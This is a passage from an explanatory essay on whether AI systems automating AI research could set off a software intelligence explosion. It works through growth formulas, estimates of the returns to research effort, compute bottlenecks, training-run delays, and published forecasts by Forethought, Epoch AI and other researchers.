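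Ho came away thinking an explosion was less likely than he had thought before, but he doesn't think the bottlenecks are strong enough to rule it out. He gives roughly a 15% chance of a gain as extreme as 100,000-fold in software efficiency within a year.

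## Estimating whether research effort pays for itself

To judge whether AI systems doing research could keep algorithmic progress accelerating, forecasters need to know how much research effort past progress took. Suppose efficiency grows 10x a year and the number of AI researchers grows at the same rate. That would be more than enough if sustaining the efficiency growth takes a workforce that doubles every year, but increasingly inadequate if it takes one that grows 100-fold every year.

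Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, gives an example in which one AI researcher writes one paper a month. The first two papers make the software twice as efficient, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that takes 18, the three doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the second and third doublings take 3 and 4.5 papers instead, the three last 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and progress accelerates. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but in the second the number of researchers grows faster than the number of papers each doubling takes.

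### The growth formula

Growth economists have a formula for this, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe the productivity of whole economies. Applied to software, it is

g = c · R^λ · A^(−β)

- A is software efficiency, and g is its growth rate.
- R is research effort, such as the number of researchers, and c is a constant.
- λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers add at any one time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make it only 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate some of each other's work.
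- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate that the same researchers can achieve.

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If A measures how efficiently the AI systems run, doubling A allows the same chips to run twice as many of them, so R is proportional to A. Replacing R with A in the formula gives

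g ∝ A^λ · A^(−β) = A^(λ − β)

The growth rate therefore rises with A if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β is greater than 1. If r equals 1, efficiency grows at a constant percentage rate. If r is below 1, growth slows, although it may start from a very high rate if automation has just added millions of researchers.

When λ = 1, the ratio r is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. This is because the formula implies that A^β grows in proportion to cumulative research, so doubling that research multiplies A by 2^(1/β), which is 2^r. The table shows what different values of r would mean after full automation, still with λ = 1.

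| r | β | Pace after each doubling of A | Length of the next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 1.26x | 21% shorter |
| 1.2 | 0.83 | 1.12x | 11% shorter |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | unchanged | unchanged |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 0.84x | 19% longer |

Two fields with the same r can still accelerate at different rates, because the exponent is λ − β. With r = 1.5 but λ = 0.5, each doubling of A raises the pace by 12% instead of 26%.

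### Estimating r from past research

No fully automated laboratory exists to study, so analysts estimate r from years when people did the research. The simplest method assumes that effort and efficiency both grew at steady rates. In the formula, g is then constant only if λ times the growth rate of R equals β times the growth rate of A, so r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. If the number of researchers in a field doubles every 13 months and efficiency doubles every 9, r is 13/9, or about 1.4.

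The best-known study of this kind is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They measured research effort in the US economy by dividing spending on intellectual property by the earnings of college-educated men, which stood in for researchers' wages. Between 1948 and 2014, research effort grew 5.15% a year, or nearly 30-fold in total, while productivity grew 1.41% a year, or about 2.5-fold. In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho reanalysed the data and noted that dividing the growth rate of productivity by that of research effort gives an r of 0.27, close to the original study's central estimate of 0.32. If AI software had an r of 0.32 and a λ of 1, each doubling of efficiency after full automation would take more than four times as long as the one before.

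Other technologies have done much better. Forethought cites Davidson's earlier estimates of about 7 for computing hardware and 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022, though it warns that these may be somewhat too high. Even so, chip research needed more and more people to sustain its progress, so an intelligence explosion is possible even if ideas get harder to find, as long as they get harder slowly enough.

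The US data are also weak evidence that research effort drives productivity at all. Both rose so steadily that their correlation is 0.974, which makes the 67 yearly observations only about as informative as three for telling λ and β apart. Erdil and colleagues could not rule out that λ is zero, in which case adding researchers would have no effect. The estimate of r is fairly precise (0.25, with a standard error of 0.06) if we assume that λ is positive, but the data don't establish that it is.

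Erdil and colleagues found better data for Stockfish, an open-source chess program. They had 255 measurements of its strength between 2013 and 2024, and the number of tests its developers ran each day. Efficiency grew 55% a year and testing grew 23%, so dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4. When they fitted a version of the growth formula to the full series, they estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. That estimate is too imprecise to show that the true value is below 1.

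Dividing growth rates can give a badly wrong value of r. If a team of constant size finds improvements more slowly every year, its effort has grown by 0%, so the division gives an infinite r even though ideas are clearly getting harder to find. The method is safe only when effort and efficiency have settled into steady growth, or when λ is large. Chess is also an awkward guide to automated AI research, because effort in the chess estimate is the number of computer tests. A laboratory in a software intelligence explosion would gain researchers but no extra chips to run tests on.

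For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues knew only the average rate of progress, and they measured effort by counting the people who had published papers on each one. They started with a range of possible values for r, centred on 1 and running from 0.03 to 37, and used the data to narrow it.

| Field | Efficiency doubled every | Period | r (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 2012–2022 | 1.4 (0.8–2.4) |
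| Reinforcement learning (use of training data) | 11 months | 2015–2019 | 1.6 (0.5–3.7) |
| Solvers for logic problems | 2 years | 1997–2018 | 3.5 (1.3–6.9) |
| Linear programming, a method of optimisation | 6.3 years | 1998–2018 | 1.1 (0.2–3.1) |

With only one rate of progress per field, researchers can't check whether the formula fits, and the results still depend partly on the starting assumptions. The intervals don't account for either problem, so the real uncertainty is larger.

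### Estimates for language models

Ho and Whitfill extended this method to language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), an article for Epoch AI. Their central estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models range from 1.2 to 1.9. Language models have the highest estimate and the only 90% interval that is entirely above 1 (1.07 to 3.21). The other two intervals are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71.

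Chan and colleagues use these figures to argue that diminishing returns would probably not prevent an intelligence explosion. They average the estimates for the three subfields, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. A λ above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. Ho and Whitfill call this unrealistic, but they hope that the ratio r is more reliable than λ and β individually. Even if it is, the speed of the acceleration depends on the individual values. Each doubling of efficiency raises the pace by 31% with the averages, but by only 21% with the same r and a λ of 1.

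A second estimate from Ho and Whitfill is less favourable to an explosion. Instead of counting papers, they measured what OpenAI put into research between 2022 and 2025. Spending on compute grew about 3.7x a year and staff about 2.3x. They gave compute two thirds of the weight, because they estimate that it accounts for about two thirds of research spending. The combined input then grew about 3.2x a year. Taking algorithmic efficiency to have grown 3x a year, r is

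ln(3) / ln(3.2) ≈ 0.95

Language models therefore have an r of about 1.9 or just under 1, depending largely on how we measure research effort. Neither measure is clearly better. Paper counts leave out AI companies' unpublished work, and OpenAI's inputs leave out what the company learned from outside researchers. So Chan's conclusion about diminishing returns is more fragile than the three central estimates suggest.

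Forethought reached its own figure partly by judgement. It took the computer-vision estimate of 1.4 as its most relevant evidence and used algorithms in general as a rough check. The median class of algorithm became 28% more efficient each year on large problems, while US programming jobs and computer science degrees grew about 7% a year, which gives an r of around 4. Davidson and Eth then allowed up to a factor of 2 for post-training and faster-running models, and perhaps another factor of 2 for new capabilities that efficiency measures miss. They arrived at a best guess of 1 to 4, which they lowered to between 0.5 and 2 for a world in which the stock of chips stops growing. These adjustments are as large as the disagreement they are meant to settle, and little data supports any of them.

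### Reasons to expect a lower value

The most serious problem is that compute grew throughout the period, which makes the estimate of r too high for a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips. The MIT team's figures on scale-dependent innovations give a rough sense of this bias, since they imply that efficiency at a fixed small scale doubled every 13 months instead of every 7. If the same research effort had produced only that slower rate, an r of 1.9 would fall to about 1.0.

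Forethought adds that researchers may have found new easy discoveries each time compute reached a new scale, and that these would stop appearing if compute stopped growing. Ho and Whitfill calculate that all their estimates fall by a factor of three, to below 1, in one standard model where research compute is a separate input and stops growing.

Spending on data causes a similar bias. The formula has no separate term for what developers spend on training data, so any progress from it is counted as the work of researchers.

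The formula also puts no limit on how much research can be done in parallel. If a laboratory suddenly had a million times as many researchers, the formula would predict an almost instant leap in efficiency, but real researchers would still have to wait for experiments to finish and build on one another's results. The available data can't test this prediction, because even AI companies' research inputs have grown only a few-fold a year. The economist Phil Trammell has proposed a different formula, in which current software quality limits how much progress extra effort can bring. In a July 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, he argues that the difficulty of dividing, coordinating and recombining the work could delay an explosion even after full automation. His formula seems more realistic at extreme speeds, but it is harder to estimate from the available data.

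### Reasons to expect a higher value

Faster software progress raises r because efficiency growth is the numerator. The estimate of 0.95 for OpenAI assumes that efficiency grows 3x a year, which is roughly the rate for pretraining alone. The table shows r at other rates from the studies of algorithmic efficiency, using the same inputs for OpenAI.

| Efficiency growth per year | r |
|---|---|
| 2x | 0.6 |
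| 3x | 0.95 |
| 6x | 1.6 |
| 10x | 2.0 |

Ho's more recent best guess of 10x would therefore more than double the estimate. His 80% interval of 2x to 50x would give values of r from 0.6 to 3.4, so uncertainty about algorithmic progress alone leaves the answer open. The calculations also assume that efficiency grew at a constant rate, although reasoning models may have sped up that growth.

Narrow measures of research effort tend to make estimates of r too low. For example, language models use residual connections, which owe much to work on computer vision, and counting only papers on language omits that work. Universities have probably added researchers and compute more slowly than AI companies have. If so, a measure that included both would grow more slowly than OpenAI's inputs, and the same progress would be attributed to a smaller increase in effort. The correction may be small, however,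 because ideas from outside the companies may often fail at the scale of frontier models.

Headcounts can also bias estimates of r when the productivity of new researchers differs from that of existing ones. If a rapidly growing field hires less productive people, effective research effort grows more slowly than the number of researchers, and dividing by the headcount makes r look too low. It looks too high if the newcomers are more productive. Erdil and colleagues note that cause and effect can also be hard to separate. Researchers may move into a field because it is already making fast progress, which could bias r in either direction.

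### From efficient training to better researchers

The derivation of r > 1 relied on the workforce growing in proportion to A, which is exactly right if A measures how efficiently AI systems run. But most of the estimates measure training efficiency, and nobody knows how many ordinary researchers a more capable model is equivalent to.

Ho and Whitfill allow for this by making the workforce proportional to A^c, where c is unknown. Replacing R with A^c in the growth formula changes the condition for acceleration from r > 1 to r > 1/c. If a 100-fold gain in training efficiency multiplies the workforce by only 10, c is 0.5 and r has to exceed 2. If the same gain multiplies the workforce by 10,000, c is 2 and r only has to exceed 0.5.

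A high c is plausible if research depends more on brilliance than on the number of researchers. But Ho and Whitfill think intelligence, if we could measure it, has plausibly grown much more slowly than effective compute. A better measure would combine training efficiency with running efficiency, but there is no agreed way to weight them.

### Limits to software efficiency

However high r is at first, it can't stay above 1 forever. A fixed set of chips can perform only a limited number of operations, and eventually no better program will exist for a given task. Forethought points out that r must reach zero at that limit, since further research would bring no improvement. It must fall below 1 before that, and progress slows once it does.

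Nobody has measured how far away the limit is. Forethought argues that it probably isn't just above the level of the first AI systems able to automate AI research. Human intelligence varies widely, and people keep gaining from larger populations and greater specialisation, with no sign of a ceiling. Those first systems will also probably need far more computation to train than a human brain performs by adulthood, which suggests that much more efficient learning is possible. This comparison doesn't show how hard the improvements would be to find.

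The simulation in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that efficiency could rise by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after full automation, which is at least a million-fold. Effective compute for training has recently grown about 10x a year, so this range is equivalent to 6 to 16 years of progress at that pace.

An explosion would end well before efficiency reached its limit. Suppose the limit is a million-fold gain, or about 20 doublings, and r falls by the same amount with each doubling until it reaches zero. If r starts at 1.9, it drops below 1 after 9 or 10 doublings, when efficiency has grown about 700-fold. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after 3 or 4 doublings, a gain of only about 10x. The starting value of r therefore affects both whether progress accelerates and for how long. Forethought adds that r is more likely to be above 1 if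 AI systems automate research soon, because human researchers will have used up less of the available improvement by then.

### Experiments that could narrow the range

Ho and Whitfill think that analysts have learned most of what they can from the historical data. Researchers, compute and efficiency all grew together, so better statistical methods can't easily separate their effects. Ho and Whitfill propose experiments that would change one factor at a time.

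Researchers could measure how much software progress comes from better data by training models with old and new algorithms on old and new data, then comparing the gains. If most of the progress came from data, Ho and Whitfill would consider an explosion less likely, unless AI systems could improve the data themselves.

Another experiment would give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and record how much each researcher improves the algorithms. This would directly address the largest bias in r. If researchers with small budgets made nearly as much progress as those with large ones, past gains would be a better guide to what a laboratory could achieve on fixed chips. AI companies could in principle run a similar experiment with AI agents, varying the number of agents independently of their compute, which is much harder with human staff.

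Ho and Whitfill also want tests of whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. Testing an idea at the frontier takes as much compute as a frontier training run, which only a few companies have. An easier alternative is to look at where past innovations came from. If they came mostly from the laboratories with the most compute, compute is probably the scarcer input, and if the same few people produced them repeatedly, talent probably is.

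A reader of the article on the Effective Altruism Forum doubted that such experiments would reveal much that machine-learning research hasn't already. They suggested studying what prevents AI systems from automating real research tasks, such as their need for large amounts of data and their difficulty in learning continuously. Such studies would help predict when full automation might arrive, but we would still need an estimate of r to predict whether progress would accelerate afterwards.

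## Testing whether research compute would hold progress back

The condition r > 1 treats research effort as a single quantity, but researchers also need chips to test their ideas. In a software intelligence explosion, the number of researchers would grow enormously while the number of chips stayed the same. Whether progress could still accelerate depends on how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma).

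### How fixed compute can limit the pace

A standard formula for combining two inputs is

Y = (a·K^ρ + (1 − a)·L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

- Y is effective research effort, which replaces R in the growth formula. If λ is 1, doubling Y doubles the pace of software progress.
- K is research compute, and L is research labour, whether human or AI.
- a is the weight on compute, between 0 and 1.
- ρ (rho) sets how easily one input can replace the other, with σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

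Suppose K and L both start at 1 and a is 0.5, so Y is also 1. K then stays fixed while L grows without limit. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero and Y approaches a limit of 0.5^(1/ρ). That limit is 2 when σ is 0.5 (ρ = −1) and 16 when σ is 0.8 (ρ = −0.25). If σ is above 1, ρ is positive, so L^ρ keeps growing and Y has no limit. Y also has no limit when σ is exactly 1, where the formula becomes K^a · L^(1−a).

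| σ | ρ | Y with 100 times the researchers | Y with a million times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | −0.43 | 3.7 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.8 | −0.25 | 5.3 | 14 | 16 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 6.0 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 1,000 | none |
| 2 | 0.5 | 30 | 250,000 | none |

Below σ = 1, the benefit of adding researchers shrinks long before Y reaches the ceiling. At σ = 0.8, the first doubling of the workforce raises Y by 39%. Once there are 1,000 times as many researchers, Y is about 8, and another doubling raises it by only 10%. Full automation could therefore make research several times faster at once, but better software would add little after that.

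Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what each case means for the feedback loop. They assumed that AI systems can fully replace human researchers and that the stock of chips is fixed. In the notation of the growth formula, software progress explodes under these conditions:

- **σ above 1:** r has to exceed 1, as before.
- **σ equal to 1:** r has to exceed 1/(1 − a). That is 2 if compute has half the weight and 3 if it has two thirds, which would explain why the estimates of Ho and Whitfill fell by a factor of three when they held compute fixed.
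- **σ below 1:** ideas have to get easier to find over time (β below zero). Human researchers alone could then cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

These conditions apply to growth that accelerates indefinitely. Even with σ below 1, progress could speed up for a while before the shortage of compute and the growing difficulty of finding ideas slowed it.

### Estimating σ from wages and chip prices

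According to Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, sceptics at Epoch AI took a value of σ from manufacturing, citing an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in US factories. With equal weights, that value would cap the speed-up at about 5x. Factories may be a poor guide to AI laboratories, so Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from AI companies' own choices.

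They assumed that companies try to get their research done as cheaply as possible. When compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, a company that can easily replace staff with compute will use much more compute per employee, while one that needs them in fixed proportions will hardly change. The estimating equation is

ln(K/L) = σ · ln(w/p) + constant

where w is the wage and p is the price of a unit of compute. Suppose compute becomes 10 times cheaper relative to wages. Compute per employee would then rise 380-fold if σ is 2.58, about 3-fold if σ is 0.5, and not at all if σ is zero.

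The data cover DeepMind (2014–2024), OpenAI (2016–2024), Anthropic (2022–2024) and DeepSeek (2023–2024), with 27 yearly observations in the regressions. Headcounts came from PitchBook, a business database, and include staff who don't do research. Whitfill and Wu calculated average pay for some years from the financial statements of DeepMind and OpenAI, and filled in the rest from job postings, salary websites and news reports. For p, they used the rental price of the chips each company was probably using at the time.

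They had no direct data on research compute, so they took each company's training compute from Epoch AI's database and divided it by three. They chose that ratio because a press report had put OpenAI's 2024 spending on research compute at a third of its spending on training. The ratio doesn't fit the later estimate, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments. If the true ratio was the same every year, getting it wrong changes only the constant in the equation, but if it changed over the decade, assuming a fixed ratio could badly distort the estimates.

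The baseline estimate of σ is 2.58, so compute and labour look like strong substitutes. Its standard error is 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for guesswork in the data.

### Why one assumption reverses the result

Whitfill and Wu then tried a version in which useful experiments have to grow with the frontier models they are meant to improve. In this version, the input that matters is the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run:

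n = x · K/T

Here T is the compute used to train a frontier model, and x measures how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs. If a run a thousandth of the size is informative enough, x is 1,000. Putting n into the production function in place of K changes the estimating equation to

ln(K/L) = σ · ln(w/p) + (1 − σ) · ln(T) + constant

The estimate of σ falls to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, or 0.42 when the guesswork is included. A negative σ is impossible in this model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the number of near-frontier experiments also grows.

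An invented example shows how the same history can support both answers. Suppose that over several years the price of compute relative to wages falls by a factor of 10, frontier training runs become 1,000 times larger, and research compute per employee grows 300-fold.

- **Counting raw compute:** its relative price fell 10-fold and companies used 300 times as much per employee. That gives σ = ln(300)/ln(10), or about 2.5.
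- **Counting near-frontier experiments:** each one needs 1,000 times the compute at a tenth of the price, so it costs 100 times as much relative to wages. The number per employee fell only to 0.3 of its earlier level. That gives σ = ln(1/0.3)/ln(100), or about 0.26.

In the first calculation, companies rushed to buy something that had become cheap, while in the second they kept buying something even though it had become extremely expensive, which suggests they couldn't do without it.

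Whitfill and Wu's checks mostly left the two results on opposite sides of 1.

| Sample or method | σ, raw compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but the 0.89 matters because it falls below the threshold of 1. The estimate is too uncertain to show that the true value is below 1. Still, the baseline's conclusion that there is no ceiling depends partly on how one prices a chip.

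Neither version is clearly right. The baseline has better data, but if it were correct, adding training compute to the equation shouldn't have changed the estimate of σ. The other version fits the data almost perfectly, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because research compute on one side of the equation is set to a third of the training compute on the other. Setting it this way also keeps the number of near-frontier experiments the same every year. Cunningham and colleagues, whose co-authors include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. Chan and colleagues conclude that compute would prevent a software intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to frontier training runs, and that nobody yet knows whether they do.

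### Cheaper experiments

One of Davidson's replies is that compute matters to research only because experiments use it. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. In the production function, doubling both inputs doubles Y whatever the value of σ. The condition for acceleration would then return to r > 1, even if researchers and experiments were poor substitutes.

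This reply also weakens the baseline estimate that seems to support it. If better methods were making experiments cheaper, the price of an experiment fell faster than the price of a chip. In the invented example, suppose methods also became 100 times as efficient. The effective price then fell 1,000-fold and effective compute per employee rose 30,000-fold, so the estimate of σ drops from 2.5 to about 1.5.

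A sceptic can answer that the experiments that matter are those near the frontier. Better algorithms also make frontier models more capable, so researchers have to test their ideas on more capable models, and the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same. A laboratory could avoid this for a time by using less and less compute to train models of constant capability. This would give it a larger AI workforce, but the individual AI researchers would be no better.

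Davidson thinks that if the sceptic's answer were right, algorithmic progress would already have slowed. Over the past decade, training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments, yet progress continued at least as fast. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth of 4–5x a year in training compute since 2010 and about 3.3x a year in the world's AI computing capacity. The continued progress is good evidence against a σ of zero, because if σ were zero, the extra researchers companies hired could not have made up for the lost experiments. It is much weaker evidence against a σ of 0.5 or 0.8, because those values let researchers partly substitute for compute, and the companies' staff were growing quickly.

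### Smaller and better-chosen experiments

Researchers could also learn more from small runs, which would raise x. If a laboratory's largest training run used as much compute as Grok 4's, about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, cutting each experiment from 1% of that to 0.001% would let it run 1,000 times as many experiments with the same total compute. Each would still use about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, slightly more than the largest of the nine budgets behind Hoffmann's scaling law. Hoffmann's team extrapolated successfully from runs of that size, though to a model far smaller than today's.

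Whitfill and Wu point out that a high but constant x doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. To change them, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating as their numbers grew. Josephson found that the algorithmic improvements that help most at scale need the most compute to find and validate, so the most important ideas may also be the hardest to test by extrapolation. Better extrapolation could therefore delay the bottleneck a lot for ordinary improvements, but much less for an advance like the transformer.

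Better researchers would also waste fewer experiments. They could choose more promising ideas, design tests that address several questions at once, and stop failing runs early. Estimates of σ from factories measure the effect of adding workers and leave out the effect of workers becoming smarter or thinking faster. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that AI progress would be 6 times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as the best one. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but if they are even roughly right, more skilled researchers could make much more progress with the same compute. The survey doesn't show how much more progress researchers with superhuman skill could make.

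Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, expects much less from a large AI workforce. His post *Lossy self-improvement* argues that copies of similar models tend to propose similar solutions, so adding agents soon stops helping. He expects the final bottleneck to be the intuition of the best few researchers and the time needed to run experiments. He also doubts that companies will hand over billions of dollars' worth of research compute to AI systems, so people would still decide which experiments to run. His first point is about today's models and might not apply to more varied or more original ones. Competitive pressure can also change how much control companies choose to give AI systems.

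### Research that needs few experiments

The production function treats research as limited by its scarcest input. Davidson suggests that AI development may instead offer several ways to improve systems, and that companies would choose whichever suits a large workforce with little compute. AI researchers could write faster code, build better tools around existing models, or improve the training data. If even one of these produced enough progress, a shortage of compute for the others wouldn't matter.

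Lambert objects that the work AI systems can do with little compute is too narrow. An agent can lower a model's loss on a test set by trial and error, but users often don't find the resulting model more useful. He says that over 90% of the difficulty in post-training comes from gaining the last 1–3% of performance without making the model worse at other things. Some of the work that needs little compute also has limited room for improvement, such as speeding up code that already uses half of a chip's capacity.

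AI labour also needs compute, since AI researchers run on the same chips as the experiments. Davidson describes an extreme case, credited to the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which a company with unlimited AI researchers has them work through a neural network's calculations in their heads instead of running it. He offers this only to show that labour can replace experiments in principle. On real chips, it would take vastly more compute than the experiment. AI labour and experiments are already competing for chips. In a July 2026 statement quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

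Models of the feedback loop often leave this competition out. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, for example, acknowledges that experiments could be a bottleneck but leaves the division of compute among its uses to future research.

### Using the formula far outside the data

Davidson also doubts that any estimate of σ from past data can describe an explosion. In the usual studies, the ratio of labour to capital varies by only about a factor of two, while an explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. With equal starting weights on labour and capital in the production function, and capital held fixed, doubling the number of researchers speeds up research by 33% if σ is 0.5, 39% if it is 0.8 and 41% if it is 1. A study could easily fail to tell these apart, but adding ever more researchers could speed up research by at most 2x if σ is 0.5 and 16x if it is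 0.8, with no limit if it is 1.

Estimates of σ tend to be higher over longer periods. Davidson cites the economist Charles Jones's hypothesis that this is because firms need time to invent production methods suited to a new mix of inputs. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks, so σ might quickly approach 1. That seems optimistic if working out the new methods requires experiments.

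Estimates from the wider economy imply that AI progress could become at most 2 to 100 times as fast, even with trillions of superintelligent researchers. Davidson also considers a maximum below 10x implausible, and has some doubts about anything below 30x. He therefore puts ρ between −0.2 and 0, or σ between 0.83 and 1. He bases this judgement partly on conversations with AI researchers, and accepts that a sceptic could say the maximum really is low.

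Davidson says that values within this range make little difference in the early stages. The difference is already noticeable with 1,000 times as many researchers, when research is about 10 times as fast at the bottom of the range and 32 times as fast at the top. With a million times as many, research is 24 times as fast at the bottom and 1,000 times as fast at the top. He gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware, despite the bottleneck. That is higher than the economic estimates would suggest.

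The companies could provide better data. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The survey would be inexpensive, and it could show whether extra researchers are nearly useless without more compute. However, to distinguish a σ of 0.8 from a σ of 1, managers would have to estimate their own team's speed-up to within about two percentage points. Asking about ten times the researchers would separate the cases better, since the speed-up would be 2.7x if σ is 0.8 and 3.2x if it is 1, but few managers have experience of such a large change. Experiments with AI agents could test changes of that size directly.

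### The time a training run takes

Time could limit progress even if experiments were plentiful. Chan and colleagues note that training runs can take three months or more, and they found no direct evidence on how much this would slow an intelligence explosion. If every new generation needs a three-month run, a company can train at most four generations one after another each year, however many researchers it has. Those researchers could prepare many improvements during each run, which might make each generation a bigger advance on the last, but no generation could help design its successor until its own training had finished.

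A company could shorten its training runs, but with the same algorithms its models would be worse. On the same chips, a nine-day run uses a tenth of the compute of a three-month run. By the corrected version of Hoffmann's scaling law, the gap above the lowest achievable loss would be about 50% larger. A tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency would make up the difference, but the company would have used the whole gain to train faster, and its new model would be no better than the old one.

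Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could instead improve the same model repeatedly through post-training. This would avoid repeating pretraining, but reinforcement learning also takes time. Khatri's results suggest that the size of the underlying model limits how much reinforcement learning can improve it. Chan and colleagues also cite Toby Ord's theoretical paper *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), on how the time between rounds of research could affect an intelligence explosion. A delay in each round slows growth but doesn't necessarily stop it, as in Fermi's reactor.

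The delay would matter most once progress had sped up. Chan and colleagues give an illustration that ignores limits on compute and time. In it, the first doubling of software efficiency after full automation takes 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. The third doubling would then take about 2.6 months, which is shorter than a three-month training run. Any further acceleration would depend increasingly on shorter runs, or on improvements that don't require a new model, such as better post-training and software that runs existing models more efficiently.

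## Calculating how fast and how far a speed-up could go

The value of r determines whether progress accelerates after full automation. To predict how fast and how far the acceleration would go, a forecaster also needs the starting pace, λ, and some idea of what would end it.

### The time to a tenfold pace

Suppose that AI systems do all the research, r is 1.5, λ is 1, and nothing else limits progress. Suppose also that these systems start out about as productive as the people they replace, so progress begins at today's pace.

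1. Since r = λ/β, β is 0.67. The growth rate of efficiency is proportional to A^(λ − β), which here is the cube root of A.
2. The pace is therefore ten times as fast once efficiency has grown 1,000-fold, or about ten doublings.
3. Integrating the growth formula adds up these ever-shorter doublings. The total time is (1 − 1/10)/(λ − β) × T/ln 2, where T is the doubling time at the starting pace. This comes to 0.9 × 3 × 1.44 × T, or 3.9T.
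4. If efficiency starts out growing 6x a year, T is 4.6 months, and progress reaches a tenfold pace after about 18 months.

At a constant pace, the same ten doublings would take 46 months. The next table keeps T at 4.6 months and varies the other two values.

| r | λ | Efficiency gain needed | Time to a tenfold pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1 | 100x | 12 months |
| 1.5 | 1 | 1,000x | 18 months |
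| 1.2 | 1 | 1 million x | 3 years |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 million x | 3 years |
| 1.5 | 0.3 | 10 billion x | 5 years |

λ matters as much as r here, although most of the debate is about r. If extra researchers mostly duplicate each other's work, progress can accelerate for years and still be far from a tenfold pace.

The measured growth of algorithmic efficiency affects the forecast twice, because it sets T and also enters the estimate of r. With OpenAI's research inputs, growth of 3x a year gave an r just below 1, so the pace never increases. Growth of 10x a year gave an r of 2.0 and shortens T to 3.6 months, so the pace is ten times as fast after about nine months.

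Full automation might also speed up research immediately by adding a very large workforce. If it made progress 8 times as fast on the first day, the next tenfold increase would take just over two months instead of 18.

The formula can't hold for long at such speeds, because with r at 1.5 it predicts infinite efficiency after 20 months, only two months after the pace reaches tenfold. Ord shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that growth can become infinite in a finite time only if the time for each cycle of the feedback loop rapidly approaches zero. Progress can still be faster than exponential without that. If a laboratory trained one generation every three months, with efficiency gains of 2x, then 4x, then 8x, its progress would keep accelerating but its efficiency would never become infinite.

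### What would cut the run short

A shortage of research compute could stop the acceleration early. In the last section, a σ of 0.8 limited research effort to 16 times its starting level. Suppose, for simplicity, that effort grows in proportion to efficiency until it reaches that ceiling and then stays there. With r at 1.5 and λ at 1, effort reaches the ceiling after 12 months, when progress is 2.5 times as fast as at the start. Progress then slows because ideas keep getting harder to find while effort stays the same. After 18 months, progress is back at its original pace, and efficiency has grown 64-fold instead of the 1,000-fold it would have grown without the ceiling.

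The full formula gives a less favorable result. At a σ of 0.8, the first doubling of the workforce raises research effort by only 39%, but maintaining the pace of progress after efficiency doubles takes 59% more effort. Progress would therefore slow from the start, apart from any initial jump.

Approaching the limits of software would have a similar effect, because r would fall. Suppose that λ is 1 and that r starts at 1.5 and falls in equal steps, reaching zero at a limit of a million-fold gain. Progress then peaks at 2.7 times its starting pace, after about 20 months and a 128-fold gain. Even with a limit of 16 orders of magnitude, the peak would be only about 11 times the starting pace.

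### Six forecasts

The published models make different assumptions about automation, so their results aren't competing estimates of the same thing. The AI Futures Project in the table is the forecasting group that published the scenario *AI 2027*.

| Model | Main assumptions | Result | Most fragile input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Full automation, fixed compute, a σ of 1, a limit to software | About a 60% chance of at least 3 years of progress in one year, and 20% of at least 10 | Distance to the limit |
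| Chan and colleagues | Full automation, constant r, no other bottleneck | Tenfold pace within about 1.5 years | r and λ |
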